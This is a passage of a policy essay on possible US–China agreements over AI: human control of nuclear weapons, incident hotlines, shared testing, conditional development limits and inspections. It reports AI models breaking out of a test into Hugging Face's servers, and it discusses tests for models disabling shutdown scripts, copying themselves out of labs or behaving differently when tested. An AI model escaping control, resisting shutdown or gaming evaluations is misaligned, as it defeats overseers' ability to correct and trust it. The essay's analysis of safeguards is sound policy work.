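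A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is more specific, and leaders have a selfish reason to honor it. A president who lets software decide on a launch gives up the office's greatest power. The promise is therefore partly self-enforcing, which matters because outsiders cannot inspect the software in another country's command posts.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests bringing in Britain, France and Russia. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Russia is harder to persuade. It voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. It also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on a launch order if an attack has killed the leadership, and may not want others to define what human control over that system means. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command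 system.

Trump, Xi and Putin had a good opportunity to address AI when they jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes the declaration as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, a list that does not include AI. The three powers promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply.

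Even a full commitment would leave much unsettled. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and proposes examining deployment and decision-making step by step to find the dangerous points. A leader who has two minutes to act on a computer's warning has little real control over the decision. Neither the commitment nor Sun's proposal would stop a laboratory from losing control of a civilian model.

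### Incident hotlines

OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company. If they had entered a Chinese hospital's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. A hotline addresses this problem. Countries can join one without taking a view on extinction, it singles out no country, and it works with only two members.

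The channel announced in September is therefore a real advance. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's announcement, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), but both governments confirmed the agreement the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the dialogue's next exchange was due by November.

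The older precedents are encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbours.

China's record with crisis hotlines is less encouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An unanswered hotline may be worse than none in a crisis, because the silence looks hostile. It would help if both sides used the line regularly for minor matters and agreed on a list of events that each must report, starting with any AI model that gets out of a laboratory's control.

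A government also has reasons not to report an incident, since admitting to an AI escape embarrasses its own company and reveals something about the company's technology to a rival. Radiation can reveal a nuclear accident to other countries, but an AI incident may leave no trace they can detect. So a hotline will probably work better for incidents that have already crossed a border than for near misses inside a laboratory, which safety researchers would most like to hear about.

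### Common testing

Neither government will readily let the other examine its best systems, given Chinese complaints about foreign test reports and American complaints about distillation. They could begin common testing without that access, either by running the same tests on their own models and exchanging the results, or by repeating each other's tests on models that anyone can download. Chinese developers publish more downloadable models at the frontier, so Americans can already examine many Chinese models without permission, while Chinese testers have no comparable access to the strongest American ones. Beijing may call this difference in access unfair.

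Some AI tests are easier to share than others. A test of whether a model helps to make biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge, so neither side will want to share it. A test of whether a model disables its shutdown script reveals much less, and it measures the behaviour that TC260, the Chinese standards committee, described in September 2026. Xiao supports joint discussion of AI evaluation, and Sun wants ways of grading risk that many countries can accept.

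The best precedent also began with unofficial experts. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later each government let the other's scientists measure the yield of a nuclear test on its territory. The experiments helped settle a long dispute over how to measure yields, and in 1990 both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

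An AI model, unlike an explosion, may behave differently when it is being tested, so a shared test could give both governments false confidence. But they would at least be arguing about the same results.

Singapore, which has already brought the two countries' researchers together, is an obvious host. Many Global South governments want evaluation tools, so they would support common testing if the tests also covered their languages. Putin insists that Russia set its own safety requirements, which would allow Russian laboratories to run the tests but probably not allow foreigners to run them in Russia.

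### Limits on the pace of development

A slowdown is the first of these proposals that would require leading states to give up something they badly want. Trump has called such proposals a conspiracy. Chinese regulators call innovation the first priority, and Chinese officials have reason to distrust any plan that comes with chip controls. Most Global South governments want better models soon. Russia would gain from a general slowdown because it is behind, but its support would not make the leading states slow down.

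Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, so he is probably closer to the doubter in the payoff example, who puts the danger at 1 per cent. Some Chinese leaders may be too. Governments with such leaders need either a benefit for holding back or monitoring good enough to make racing alone unattractive.

Easing export controls is the benefit people mention most often, but advanced chips would help China build the systems the agreement was meant to delay. The chips may also be losing value to Beijing. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips Washington lets them buy, because they are trying to build their own supply. He added that they are probably many years behind. Lower tariffs, or chips that inspectors can monitor, might be better incentives. Governments have paid for restraint before. The Montreal Protocol, which protects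 the ozone layer, has had a fund since 1990 that helps poorer countries replace harmful chemicals.

History suggests that unmonitored pauses are fragile. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The arms agreements of 1972 lasted longer, partly because satellites could count missile silos and both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites. Satellites can also detect a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a superintelligence or streaming video. The 2025 proposal for an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence therefore combines limits on training with the tracking of chips and checks on how developers use them. A cap on computing power would still become less effective over time, as better methods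 let developers build more capable systems without exceeding it.

A conditional limit seems more feasible than a general slowdown. Developers would continue until a model failed an agreed test, for instance by copying itself out of its laboratory, then stop until they had fixed the fault. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can easily sign this, because they expect never to have to stop. Both countries already have written versions of such a limit, in the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul and in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red zone.

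A conditional limit is weak because the temptation to cheat would be greatest when the test result came in. A company that had spent billions on a model would look hard for reasons to doubt the test. Common testing therefore has to be in place before the limit takes effect, and governments would have to agree beforehand who decides whether a model has failed.

### An international inspectorate

An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would give outsiders the right to enter laboratories and data centres. Almost every major position examined so far blocks it. The United States rejects global regulation of AI and called even a panel of scientists an overreach. Russia wants to set its own requirements for AI. China supports an international institution in principle, but the cooperation organisation it founded in Shanghai has no inspectors. Khamenei expected such a body to ration Iran's access to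 AI. Smaller countries that want a say in the rules could support an inspectorate, especially if it gave them technical help.

The IAEA is an awkward model for AI, since inspectors would have to start with the strongest powers. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the first plan to put the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected that the plan would protect the American lead until the new system was in place, and the plan failed. Chinese objections to Amodei's plan are very similar.

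The chemical weapons treaty of 1997 is fairer, since its inspectors visit every member with relevant facilities, including the United States. The most useful precedent may be the American–Soviet treaty of 1987 that banned intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. The two sides distrusted each other, but neither had to rely on international officials. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, so inspection doesn't guarantee that an agreement lasts.

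For AI, this suggests starting with reciprocal inspections by the United States and China, perhaps only to count and seal chips, which would expose fewer trade secrets than examining models. Other states could join as they acquired large data centres. Countries that joined later would want guaranteed access in return for accepting inspection, and Iran's experience shows that the guarantee has to hold even if one powerful member leaves.

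| Agreement | Main obstacle | Closest precedent | Prospects at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | American dislike of regulation | G20 principles, 2019 | Already exist, with vague wording |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Russia and North Korea | US–China statement, 2024 | In place between Washington and Beijing; wider agreement possible |
| Incident hotline | Reluctance to report or to answer | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Agreed, but unproven |
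| Common testing | Fear of theft and of biased results | Joint nuclear measurements, 1988 | Possible, starting with shutdown tests |
| Limits on pace | Washington, Beijing and weak monitoring | Arms agreements, 1972 | Unlikely; conditional limits are more likely |
| International inspectorate | Nearly all the major powers | Factory inspections under the 1987 treaty | Very unlikely before limits on pace |

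An accident could change this order quickly, as Chernobyl did for the reporting of nuclear accidents. If both governments came to believe that a system had nearly escaped control, they might judge the danger great enough to justify holding back. But if each suspected the other of causing the event deliberately, both could race faster.
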